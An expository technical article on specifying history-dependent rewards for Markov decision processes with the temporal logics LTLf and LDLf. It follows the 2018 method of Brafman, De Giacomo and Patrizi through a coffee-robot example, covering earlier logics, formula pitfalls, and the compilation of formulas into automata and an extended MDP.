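# LTLf/LDLf non-Markovian rewards: the method of Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi

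## Why some rewards depend on history

Designers of planning and learning systems specify what an agent should do by assigning numerical rewards to what happens, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the largest total. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, a reward can depend only on the current state and action. For many ordinary goals, however, the value of an action depends on something that happened earlier, perhaps much earlier. For example, someone may want a robot to bring coffee after they ask for it, and a building manager may want the robot to enter a restricted area only after it has obtained permission.

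In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) gave a method for specifying rewards that depend on history. The designer writes each desired behaviour as a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually", and assigns the formula a numerical reward. An algorithm compiles the formulas into automata, which are machines with finitely many states, and combines these with the original model. The result is a larger Markov decision process, so the usual planning and learning methods apply to it.

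### Decision processes with and without memory

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple M = ⟨S, A, Tr, R⟩, where S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing a in s. For a household robot, a state might record whether someone is asking for coffee at this moment and whether there is coffee on the table.

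A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind is a function ρ : S → A, which looks only at the present state: whenever someone asks, fetch coffee. A trace is the record of what happened, a finite sequence of steps π₁, …, πₙ in which each step πᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) pairs a state with the action that the agent took there. Since people usually prefer their coffee sooner, later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a trace is

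v(π) = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻¹ · (reward at step i),

and the value of a policy is the average of v(π) over the traces that the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability.

A reward is Markovian if the latest pair (s, a) settles it. "One point whenever there is coffee on the table" is Markovian. "One point for coffee that someone asked for" is not, if the state records only current requests and current deliveries. Nor is a reward for entering a restricted area with permission: at the door the robot's state may contain the door and nothing about the permission that came an hour ago. To cover such cases Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, studied decision processes whose rewards depend on history, now usually called non-Markovian reward decision processes (NMRDPs). An NMRDP keeps S, A and Tr and changes only the type of the reward function:

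R : (S × A)∗ → ℝ,

where (S × A)∗ is the set of all finite sequences of state-action pairs. The definition has lasted; *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) contains it unchanged. Note that the world itself remains memoryless. What an action does still depends only on the present state, and history matters only to the payment. The reverse case also exists: in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) history governs the effects of actions while the reward is Markovian.

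### A coffee robot

Suppose that at each step a robot sees exactly one of three things: nothing, a request, or coffee. Its two actions are "wait", which leads to a request or nothing with probability 0.5 each, and "bring", which leads to coffee or nothing with probability 0.5 each because the coffee machine fails half the time. The process starts at "nothing", and the discount factor is 0.9. The intended reward is 1 for each request served. A request stays pending until coffee arrives, and any further request before then merges with it, so one coffee earns at most 1. The robot should earn the reward at the step when it sees the coffee.

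Consider two traces:

- (nothing, wait), (request, bring), (nothing, bring), (coffee, wait)
- (nothing, wait), (nothing, wait), (nothing, bring), (coffee, wait)

The first trace earns 1 at its fourth step, which is 0.9³ = 0.729 after discounting. The second earns nothing because nobody made a request, even though the last two steps of both traces are identical. After the failed "bring" in the first trace, the robot sees "nothing", just as it does when there has been no request, so the current observation no longer determines whether a request is pending. Using a longer window of recent steps doesn't solve this, because the machine can fail any number of times in a row. For any fixed window length, there is a trace in which the request came just before the window.

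A designer can specify a Markovian reward with a table of six numbers, one for each pair of observation and action. A table listing the reward for every history would be infinite, because the process has no last step. The number of histories also grows quickly with their length. From the fixed start there are 2 · 4ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories of n steps, which is 524,288 for ten steps and about 550 billion for twenty. As Brafman and colleagues point out, the designer must therefore describe the rewarded histories implicitly, by some property that they share.

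Description is only half of the trouble. The standard methods for solving MDPs rest on an equation due to Richard Bellman, which Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give as

v∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) v∗(s′) ].

The best achievable value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads. This equation assumes that each state has one such value. In the coffee example, with the best behaviour from then on, "nothing" is worth 2.475 if a request is pending and 2.025 if not, so no single number v∗(nothing) is correct. Similarly, R(coffee, wait) is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so the reward is not a function of the state and action alone. According to Brafman and colleagues, this problem affects all existing solution methods except possibly Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates values by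 simulating whole runs.

A designer who forces the wish into a Markovian reward anyway can do real damage. Let the reward be 1 for every coffee. The best policy for that reward is to bring at every step, and Bellman's equation gives it a value of 4.5. But a robot that never waits never sees a request, so under the intended reward it earns exactly 0. A more careful designer might pay a bonus for the pair (request, bring). The best policy is then to bring when a request is in view and to wait otherwise. Its value under the intended reward is easy to find, because with this policy coffee only ever arrives straight after a request:

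- V(nothing) = 0.45 V(request) + 0.45 V(nothing)
- V(request) = 0.45 V(coffee) + 0.45 V(nothing)
- V(coffee) = 1 + V(nothing)

The solution is V(nothing) = 4.05 / 2.9, or about 1.397. None of the eight policies with one fixed action per observation does better. But this policy still wastes every failed attempt, because the robot goes back to waiting until somebody asks again.

| Policy | Value from the start, intended reward |
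|---|---|
| Always bring | 0 |
| Bring at "nothing" and "request", wait at "coffee" | 1.143 |
| Bring at "request", otherwise wait | 1.397 |
| Bring while a request is pending, otherwise wait | 2.025 |

Learning does not solve this problem. Gaon and Brafman observe that a learner that does not account for the history dependence may settle on always making coffee or never making it, whatever the user asks for, depending on how frequent requests are and the cost of making coffee.

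The last policy in the table needs one extra bit of memory, "request pending". Once that bit is part of the state, the reward is Markovian again and Bellman's equation holds. An MDP with such additions is called an extended MDP. According to Gaon and Brafman, a suitable addition exists in all but pathological cases. It is easy to find by hand for one robot and one kind of request, but much harder for a dozen interacting requirements, and every superfluous distinction multiplies the number of states that the solver must handle. Research on NMRDPs has therefore concentrated on choosing a language for describing the rewarded histories and an automatic translation from that language into an extended MDP that is no bigger than necessary.

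### Two earlier proposals

Bacchus and colleagues attached rewards to formulas of a temporal logic and gave an algorithm that constructs an equivalent MDP. Their logic, PLTL, looks backwards. Besides the usual "and", "or" and "not" it has operators for "at the previous step", "at some point in the past", "always in the past" and "since", and a formula holds or fails at the last state of a history. The intended reward of the coffee robot goes into it neatly:

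coffee ∧ previously (¬coffee since request).

The reward applies when there is coffee now and, as of one step ago, there had been a request with no coffee after it. The simpler formula "coffee now and a request at some point in the past" would be wrong because it rewards every coffee after the first request.

The translation uses the fact that "¬coffee since request" holds now if there is a request now, or if there is no coffee now and the same formula held one step ago. Its present truth therefore depends only on the present observation and one stored bit, which records whether a request is pending. In general, the extended state stores the truth values of parts of the reward formulas. The 1996 work was designed for solvers such as value iteration and policy iteration, which enumerate every state, so its goal was an extended MDP with as few states as possible. A preliminary pass works out,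 for each state, which parts of the formulas can still affect a later reward, and the construction stores only those. This pass takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, even the smallest extended MDP is larger than the original by a factor exponential in the length of the formulas. For example, a reward that depends on whether a condition held exactly k steps ago needs k additional bits, because the state must record whether the condition held at each of the last k steps.

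A year later, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) kept the logic but gave up minimality. It added temporal variables to a compact description of the problem and relied on solvers that never list the states and can often ignore a variable once it is no longer relevant.

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, had a third kind of solver in view: heuristic search that starts from the initial state, builds new states only as it reaches them, and can stop at any time with a usable policy. An expensive pass over the whole state space beforehand would defeat the purpose. They therefore turned to a logic of the future, $FLTL, with a special symbol $ that stands for "reward now". In this logic the coffee reward reads

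always (request → next (¬coffee until (coffee ∧ $))).

From the step after a request, there is no coffee until a step with both coffee and a reward ($). ("Until" is weak here, so the coffee need never come.) After every step, the method rewrites the formula into what must still hold in the future, a technique called progression. It first tries the rewriting with $ set to false, and if the result is a contradiction, a reward is due. This happens when coffee arrives with a request outstanding, so the robot gets its point then, but it gets nothing for coffee that wasn't requested.

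Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the two styles of specification with rewards that parents give. A parent who gives children dessert because they were good all day is looking back, while one who promises a film if they tidy their room is looking forward. The forward style makes it possible to write a formula that gives a reward now if coffee comes at the next step, so that a present reward depends on the future. Thiébaux and colleagues exclude such formulas from their method, and their software raises an exception if a formula progresses to a contradiction that no reward can repair.

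This translation guarantees a weaker property called blind minimality. No two extended states share both the same underlying state and the same rewards under every conceivable continuation, including those the world cannot produce. If the coffee machine were permanently broken, a blind-minimal process would still keep the memory of requests that a truly minimal process would drop. In exchange, the solver needs no look-ahead and builds only the states it visits.

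Thiébaux and colleagues also wrote the first reported implementation of methods for NMRDPs. In their experiments with n separate reward formulas of equal value, the backward-looking translation claimed to be minimal in 1996 produced an MDP whose size relative to the original grew linearly with n, because it kept apart histories that lead to the same future rewards. The $FLTL version stayed within three times the original size. They also found that the type of reward and even the wording of the formula affected running time much more than the dynamics of the domain did.

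### What the 2018 paper set out to improve

Brafman and colleagues thought that newer theory could work better than either earlier language. Logicians had by then developed temporal logics for finite traces and algorithms that turn their formulas into automata. These logics suit NMRDPs because a history of an NMRDP is a finite trace. Brafman and colleagues objected that $FLTL is little used elsewhere and has more complicated semantics. They proposed LDLf instead, which adds regular expressions to the finite-trace logic LTLf.

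Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi claim greater expressive power without increasing worst-case complexity. LDLf is strictly more expressive than PLTL, because it is strictly more expressive than LTLf, which has the same power as PLTL, but they say only "most likely" when comparing with $FLTL. They also aim for a minimal extended MDP that is compositional, so that adding a reward formula means adding one automaton and leaving the rest unchanged. Finally, they want to build the automata forwards, by progression, so that a search can avoid unreachable states, as in the 2006 work.

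In the 2017 preprint *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi listed the last of these aims, blind minimality, among the advantages of their approach. In the paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2018, they conceded that they "cannot claim to provide blind minimality" and only speculated that similar guarantees should hold.

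Camacho, Chen and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time, and the 2018 paper acknowledges in a footnote that their work was independent. In *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2017), they also wrote rewards in LTLf, compiled them into automata and incorporated the automata into an MDP. They were mainly concerned with a practical problem, which is that leading planners look only a short way ahead and get little guidance from a reward that arrives at the end of a long sequence. To address this, they added intermediate rewards, which significantly improved performance on problems from an international planning competition.

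Brafman and colleagues ran no experiments. Their paper consists of definitions, constructions, theorems and many example formulas. The equivalence between an NMRDP and its extended MDP can be proved, so it doesn't need experiments. Whether the automata remain small enough to be useful is an empirical question, and for that they rely on an earlier experimental study of automata constructions by Deian Tabakov and Moshe Vardi.

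## Writing the reward as a temporal formula

A temporal formula is true or false of a trace. Each step of the trace makes some propositions true and the rest false. In the coffee process, the propositions are "request", "coffee" and one for each action, so the step (request, bring) makes "request" and "bring" true and "coffee" false.

### LTLf

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying programs that run for ever. LTLf has the same syntax but applies to finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out what this change does to the logic, and according to Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, most work on logical reward specification still uses LTLf. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "implies" it has these operators, defined here at step i of a trace with n steps:

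- ○φ ("next"): step i + 1 exists, and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some step from i to n.
- □φ ("always"): φ holds at every step from i to n.
- last: there is no next step.

A formula holds on a trace if it holds at the first step. Some familiar formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. ○φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, and many users therefore also need a "weak next", which is true there. □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ holds at the last step. "Eventually" in LTLf means "by the end of the trace", or "by now" when the trace is the history so far.

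### LDLf

LDLf adds regular expressions, the notation programmers use for search patterns. Its formulas φ and path expressions ρ have the grammar

φ ::= tt | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ⟨ρ⟩φ

ρ ::= θ | φ? | ρ₁ + ρ₂ | ρ₁; ρ₂ | ρ*

where tt is "true" and θ is any combination of propositions without temporal operators. A path expression describes a stretch of the trace. The expression θ matches a single step at which θ holds. The test φ? matches no steps at all and only checks that φ holds at the current point. The plus sign is a choice, the semicolon puts one stretch after another, and the star repeats a stretch any number of times, including zero.

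The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace starting at the current point matches ρ and φ holds where that stretch ends. The formula [ρ]φ is true if φ holds at the end of every matching stretch. A proposition standing alone, such as coffee, is short for ⟨coffee⟩tt, so it can be true only at a step of the trace. The abbreviation "end" stands for [true]¬tt, which requires something false to hold after any further step and so is true only when no steps remain. Hence ⟨ρ⟩end means that the whole trace matches ρ, and any regular expression can be turned into a formula this way. The LTLf operators are also abbreviations in LDLf. For example, ○φ stands for ⟨true⟩(φ ∧ ¬end).

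### What a formula pays

The designer supplies a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each a formula and a number. After every step the agent receives

R(π) = Σ rᵢ over all i such that π satisfies φᵢ,

where π is the entire history up to that step. The rule pays for prefixes: a formula that stays true pays again at every step. Two of the patterns in Brafman and colleagues show how much this matters. For a goal g,

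- ⟨(¬g)*; g⟩end pays once, when g first holds;
- ⟨true*; g; true*⟩end pays when g first holds and at every step after that.

With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, reaching g is worth 1 at that moment under the first formula and 10 under the second. The second is ◇g, which many people would write for "reach g". To give the reward only at steps where g holds, an LTLf user must write ◇(g ∧ last).

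The rule for the restricted area is longer:

⟨((¬restr)*; perm; (¬restr)*; restr)*; (¬restr)*⟩end.

The formula requires the robot to stay out of the area until it gets permission, after which it can enter immediately or wait. The robot can repeat this sequence any number of times and finish with a period of any length outside. Each entry requires a new permission. The robot receives the reward at every step until it breaks the rule, so a robot that never goes near the area receives as much as one that does useful work there.

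In another example, a physician should repeatedly check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), and from time to time upload the records to a server (c). The formula is ⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end. The physician receives the reward only when an upload has just completed a history with this structure. Brafman and colleagues give an LTLf version with five conjuncts for the case where a, b and c are mutually exclusive. That version also needs one of the three to happen at every step, since otherwise it accepts a history in which the physician does nothing.

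LDLf can also reward an agent for following a program, because "if" and "while" are abbreviations for path expressions:

- if θ then ρ₁ else ρ₂ is (θ?; ρ₁) + (¬θ?; ρ₂);
- while θ do ρ is (θ?; ρ)*; ¬θ?.

One of the paper's programs repeats two instructions: while it is hot, turn the air-conditioning on if it is off, and otherwise don't turn it off; then do anything for one step. When the program is placed inside ⟨(…)*⟩end, the resulting formula gives a reward at each step that is not hot, provided the agent has followed the instructions at every hot step so far. It gives no reward during a hot spell, because the program is then in the middle of its loop. If the agent fails to follow the instructions once, it never receives this reward again.

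The same paper gives a simpler program meant to enforce the air-conditioning rule "at every point", but as printed it holds on no finite trace. It has the form [true*]⟨…⟩true, so the final "true" requires another step at every point, including the point after the last step.

### What LTLf cannot express

De Giacomo and Vardi collected the classical results on the expressive power of both logics. LTLf can express exactly the properties that first-order logic can state about the positions of a trace, their order and the propositions true at each. These are also the properties definable by star-free regular expressions, which allow complement but no unrestricted repetition. LDLf can express everything that regular expressions can, which is equivalent to monadic second-order logic, where formulas can also quantify over sets of positions. Deciding whether a formula has any satisfying trace is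 PSPACE-complete for both logics, so LDLf's extra power does not raise the worst-case complexity. LDLf also has direct ways to write "and" and "not", which ordinary regular expressions lack.

The standard example of a property that LDLf can express and LTLf cannot is even length, ⟨(true; true)*⟩end. Among traces that repeat a single identical step, an LTLf formula is either true of every trace beyond some length or false of every one, so it cannot distinguish even lengths from odd ones.

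Brafman and colleagues give the physician's formula as an example that may have no LTLf equivalent when a, b and c can be true together, "as in the limit case where a = b = c = true". But LTLf can express the formula in that limit case as "true", because ((true; true)*; true)* matches a single step, and repeating single steps gives a trace of any length. The example works if a and b are always true and c varies. On traces where c holds only at the last step, the formula then requires an even number of steps before that step, which LTLf cannot express.

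The restricted-area rule is a similar case. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, thought it "very unlikely" that an LTLf version exists. The answer depends on whether permission and entry can happen at the same step. If they can't, LTLf can express the rule by forbidding entry before the first permission and, after each entry, forbidding another until there is a new permission. If they can, no LTLf version exists, because the formula matches traces where both hold at every step only when their length is even, a condition LTLf can't express. In practice, LDLf is often just more convenient, and its additional power matters when a rule has to count or pair up events that look alike.

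The past logic PLTL has the same limits as LTLf, because reading a history backwards turns each past operator into a future one. For $FLTL, a logic with a special symbol for "reward now", the 2018 paper cites work by John Slaney and Charles Gretton showing that regular expressions can capture its well-behaved formulas. Gretton also devised a variant of $FLTL with the same expressive power as LDLf.

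Brafman and colleagues add that future logics are more natural to write. That is less clear, since under the prefix rule the designer always asks what has happened by now, which is a question about the past. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, later showed that backward-looking versions of LTLf and LDLf have the same expressive power as the originals and give an exponential improvement in computing the automaton. To get this improvement, the designer has to write in the past version from the start, because translating into it takes a lot of computation.

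### Three formulas for the coffee robot

The intended reward is 1 for each request served. Below are three attempts to write this as a formula, each with reward 1. The values follow from the coffee process; Brafman and colleagues give no numerical example.

The *response formula* □(request → ◇coffee), "every request is eventually served", is the 2018 paper's own formula for its opening example. On a prefix, "eventually" means "by now", so the formula holds, and gives a reward of 1, at every step where no request is pending. A robot that always brings coffee never sees a request, so it collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, the maximum possible. A robot that serves requests properly collects only 5.5, because it gets no reward while a request is pending. Replacing the reward with a penalty of 1 for each step with a pending request doesn't help, because preventing requests would still avoid every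 penalty.

The *loose formula* is ⟨true*; request; true*; coffee⟩end, which means "coffee now, and a request at some earlier step". It fits the paper's pattern for rewarding g whenever it follows c. It correctly gives no reward before the first request, but after that it rewards every coffee. Once a request has been made, the best policy is to keep bringing coffee forever, with value V = 0.45(1 + V) + 0.45V, so V = 4.5. Under the intended reward the same behaviour is worth 0.818, because only the first coffee answers the request.

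The *strict formula* must tie each coffee to a request that is still open:

⟨((¬request)*; request; (¬coffee)*; coffee)*; (¬request)*; request; (¬coffee)*; coffee⟩end.

Each block matches the steps up to a request and then up to the first coffee after it. Any further requests before that coffee match (¬coffee)* and count as one with the first. Unrequested coffees match (¬request)* and bring no reward. The formula holds exactly when a block has just finished, so the agent receives the reward once for each pending request it serves.

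| Formula | Best policy for it | Value by the formula | Value by the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Always bring | 10 | 0 |
| Loose | Wait for one request, then always bring | 3.682 | 0.669 |
| Strict | Bring while a request is pending, otherwise wait | 2.025 | 2.025 |

The strict formula has a shorter equivalent, ⟨true*; request; (¬coffee)*; coffee⟩end. It differs from the loose formula only in having (¬coffee)* instead of true* between request and coffee, and it is equivalent to the PLTL formula for this reward. The 2018 paper's pattern for "only the first achievement of g that follows c" is similar, but it is written ⟨true*; c; ¬g; (¬g)*; g⟩end. The extra ¬g requires at least one step between c and g. A designer who copied this pattern would give no reward for coffee that arrived at the next step after the request, even though that is the best service the robot can give.

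### Paying only for the complete trace

For tasks that end, the designer may want to evaluate the whole trace once. Brafman and colleagues then define the value of a trace as the sum of the rewards rᵢ for the formulas that the complete trace satisfies, and prefixes earn nothing. To handle this case in the same framework, they add an action "stop", whose only effect is to make a new proposition "done" true. No action is possible after that, and each reward formula φ becomes done ∧ φ.

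Taken literally, done ∧ φ checks done at the first step of the trace, because done has no temporal operators. But the formula is evidently meant to give the reward when the agent has just stopped, which can be written as φ ∧ ⟨true*; stop⟩end.

The choice between the two rules changes what the agent should do. Under the prefix rule, an agent can satisfy one formula now and another later and keep both rewards. Under the complete-trace rule, it gets no credit for past achievements, so it has to make as many formulas as possible true at the same moment. This suits a planning problem with a goal, but it suits the coffee robot badly. With the response formula, the robot can stop at its first step and earn the full reward of 1, because no request is pending. If later rewards count for less, every other behaviour earns less. With the strict formula, the robot serves one request and then stops with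 the coffee in view, because further service would add no reward.

### How often people and language models get formulas wrong

Mistakes like these are common. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, including De Giacomo, asked people to write LTL and LTLf formulas for simple sentences about three coloured lights. Students on a course about LTLf synthesis and planning got 21% of the formulas wrong in one year and 25% in the next. Respondents at a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% wrong, although they were short of time and fewer than half claimed to know LTLf well.

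For "red is on exactly once", 14 people mistakenly wrote a formula requiring red to come on at some point and stay off afterwards, which leaves everything before that point unconstrained. The loose formula similarly leaves the steps between the request and the coffee unconstrained. In seven answers, people overlooked that □(red → ○(¬red ∧ ○red)) fails on every finite trace containing a red light, because each red light requires another one two steps later. The air-conditioning program fails for a related reason.

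Published papers contain such mistakes too. De Giacomo and Vardi give true*; (¬ψ + true*; φ) as a regular expression for □(ψ → ◇φ), but it also accepts a trace in which ψ holds at some step, φ doesn't hold then or later, and ψ is false at the last step. The 2017 preprint presents two formulas as equivalent, although the LDLf one requires the robot to close a door immediately after opening it and the LTLf one lets the robot close it at any later time.

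Practice with feedback is one remedy. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built an online tutor in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common misconception was assuming an "always" that the formula did not contain.

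Language models can draft the formulas instead. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 LTL formulas at random, described each in English in four ways, and asked models to recover a logically equivalent formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68% of the descriptions and GPT-5.5 on 63%. Success fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested. The test is hard, with formulas of up to 80 symbols, whereas the strict coffee rule needs about ten in LTLf. Some of the difficulty also came from the English, since manually correcting 29% of the machine-written paraphrases raised average success by about ten percentage points.

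Ordinary requirements can also be hard to translate because they leave out conditions or don't state their assumptions about timing. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. They concluded that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for this work. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that models handle the logical structure well but are notably worse at tying the propositions to conditions in the world.

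Someone still has to check the formula, and people who need help writing one usually need help reading it too. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore use the model to generate an explanation of which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm the translation before the system acts.

Neither check would catch the response formula, because it correctly translates "every request is eventually served" and a user who wanted that would confirm it. The problem is rewarding it at every step when the robot can prevent requests. A designer can discover this by computing the best policy for the formula and looking at what the robot does.

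## Turning the formulas into an equivalent Markovian process

Brafman and colleagues compile each reward formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). The DFA reads the history one step at a time and is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. They then add the automata's current states to the state of the original process.

### Rewriting a formula after each step

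The compiler first puts the formula into negation normal form, in which "not" appears only directly in front of propositions. This takes linear time and uses rules such as ¬⟨ρ⟩φ = [ρ]¬φ. A lone proposition such as request is short for ⟨request⟩tt, so its negation is [request]ff (ff means "false") rather than ⟨¬request⟩tt. The two differ only at the point after the last step, where [request]ff is true and ⟨¬request⟩tt is false. Because [true*] also covers that point, translating "every request is eventually served" as [true*](⟨¬request⟩tt ∨ ⟨true*⟩coffee) gives a formula that is false on every finite trace.

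The main work is done by a function ∂, which carries out progression. For a formula φ and a step Θ, ∂(φ, Θ) is what the rest of the trace must satisfy for φ to hold now. Its main rules are:

- ∂(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, Θ) = ∂(φ₁, Θ) ∧ ∂(φ₂, Θ), and similarly for "or";
- ∂(⟨θ⟩φ, Θ) = φ if θ holds at Θ, and false otherwise;
- ∂(⟨ψ?⟩φ, Θ) = ∂(ψ, Θ) ∧ ∂(φ, Θ);
- ∂(⟨ρ₁ + ρ₂⟩φ, Θ) = ∂(⟨ρ₁⟩φ, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨ρ₂⟩φ, Θ);
- ∂(⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩φ, Θ) = ∂(⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩φ, Θ);
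- ∂(⟨ρ*⟩φ, Θ) = ∂(φ, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ*⟩φ, Θ).

The rules for [ρ] mirror these, with "and" and "or" exchanged. If ρ contains only tests, it can match no steps, and the rule for the star would call itself forever. Brafman and colleagues therefore mark the repeated copy of ⟨ρ*⟩φ. The function treats a marked formula as false, and the mark disappears once ρ has used up a step. A variant, ∂(φ, ε), determines whether φ holds if the trace stops here. It makes ⟨θ⟩φ false and [θ]φ true.

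As an example, take ⟨(¬g)*; g⟩end, which rewards the first time g holds. The rules for sequence and star give

∂(⟨g⟩end, Θ) ∨ ∂(⟨¬g⟩⟨(¬g)*⟩⟨g⟩end, Θ).

If g is false at Θ, the left part is false and the right part leaves ⟨(¬g)*⟩⟨g⟩end, which is the original formula written differently. If g is true, the right part is false and the left part leaves "end". This holds if the trace stops now, so the history is accepted. Any further step turns "end" into ff, which nothing can satisfy. The result is an automaton with three states:

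| State | Next state if g is false | Next state if g is true | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting: ⟨(¬g)*; g⟩end | Waiting | Accepting | No |
| Accepting: end | Dead | Dead | Yes |
| Dead: ff | Dead | Dead | No |

### From formulas to automata

Progression always leaves a single formula in this example, but in general it can leave alternatives, as with the short version of the strict coffee formula, ⟨true*; request; (¬coffee)*; coffee⟩end. When a request comes, ∂ returns the disjunction of the whole formula and ⟨(¬coffee)*; coffee⟩end, because the coffee at the end may answer this request or a later one. The compiler therefore first builds a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), which may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if some sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. Each NFA state is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must all satisfy.

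*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) contains an earlier version of this algorithm and sketches why it is correct. The function ∂ describes an alternating automaton, a machine that can branch both into alternatives and into copies that must all succeed. The algorithm converts this automaton into an ordinary NFA.

A DFA has only one next state for each input, so each of its states represents a set of states that the NFA could be in. The short coffee formula gives four such sets. The longer version, made of repeated blocks, needs only three states: "no request pending", "request pending" and "just served". The short formula's extra state covers a step with both coffee and a new request. The short formula counts that step as serving the old request and opening a new one, while the longer formula ignores the new request. Coffee and a new request never occur in the same step of the coffee process,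 so three states are enough for either version.

The last step is to minimise the DFA. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method, starts with two groups of states, accepting and non-accepting. It splits a group whenever the same input takes its members to different groups, and stops when no group needs splitting. In the g example, a program that compares formulas as strings would treat ⟨(¬g)*; g⟩end and ⟨(¬g)*⟩⟨g⟩end as different states. Minimisation merges them because every input takes both to the same group.

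The 2018 paper correctly defines a trace as accepted if the final set contains an accepting NFA state, but then restates this condition as the set containing {true}. In the g example, the set after the first g contains only {end}, so an implementation that used the restated test would withhold the reward. The restated test fits the 2017 preprint, where a special proposition marks the last step of the trace.

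### How large the automata get

An NFA state is a set of subformulas and a DFA state is a set of NFA states, so the size of the DFA can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. With five subformulas, the NFA can have at most 32 states and the DFA at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Some short formulas produce large DFAs. For "g held exactly ten steps ago", an NFA needs 12 states, but the smallest DFA has 2,048.

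Brafman and colleagues' claim that LDLf adds no worst-case complexity over the earlier logics is true relative to LTLf but not PLTL. A past formula in PLTL needs an automaton of only singly exponential size, because storing one truth value per subformula is enough.

They also say that the DFA is manageable in most cases, citing a study by Tabakov and Vardi. That study used randomly generated automata, which may not resemble automata compiled from formulas, as Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues point out in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020). They studied LTLf formulas from synthesis, the task of constructing a controller that satisfies a formula whatever its environment does. They report evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice, although compilation was still the bottleneck in synthesis. They also found that the minimal DFA for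 the reversed language was often about as large as the DFA for the original formula, or larger, even though the upper bound on its size is exponentially smaller. The theoretical advantage of past formulas may therefore matter little in practice.

More recent tools support the claim that most automata are manageable. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used the automata library Spot on 1,145 competition problems, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas. With a five-minute limit on a laptop, only 30 problems timed out while the tool was compiling the individual formulas. The best of the four synthesis methods solved 1,060 problems, so another 55 failed after compilation, when the tool had to combine the automata and solve the resulting game. Compiling the formulas separately probably helped. In *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017), Spot could not handle single formulas assembled from more than four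 small patterns. These results are for LTLf games against an adversary, so they are only indirect evidence about LDLf rewards in MDPs.

### The extended MDP

Suppose the designer has m reward formulas. Let automaton i have states Qᵢ, transition function δᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ, and let its formula carry the reward rᵢ. The extended MDP keeps the original actions and has

- states S′ = Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S;
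- transition probabilities Tr′((q₁, …, qₘ, s), a, (q₁′, …, qₘ′, s′)) = Tr(s, a, s′) if δᵢ(qᵢ, (s, a)) = qᵢ′ for every i, and 0 otherwise;
- rewards R′((q₁, …, qₘ, s), a) = Σ rᵢ over all i such that δᵢ(qᵢ, (s, a)) is in Fᵢ.

The world changes state exactly as before, and each automaton reads the current step and changes state too. The agent receives a formula's reward whenever that formula's automaton enters an accepting state. As printed, the 2018 definition has δᵢ read only s, but the automaton must also read the action because formulas can mention actions.

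Brafman and colleagues take their definition of equivalence from Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. It requires a function τ from extended states to original states and a function σ in the other direction, such that:

1. τ(σ(s)) = s for every original state s.
2. If action a can lead from s₁ to s₂, then from every extended version of s₁ it leads to exactly one extended version of s₂, with the same probability.
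3. If a trajectory of the original process and one of the extended process match step by step, and the extended one starts at σ(s₀), they earn the same rewards.

The construction satisfies all three conditions. The first holds because τ drops the automaton states and σ adds the initial ones. The second holds because a DFA has exactly one next state for each input, which is why an NFA would not be enough. The third holds because each automaton accepts exactly the histories that satisfy its formula.

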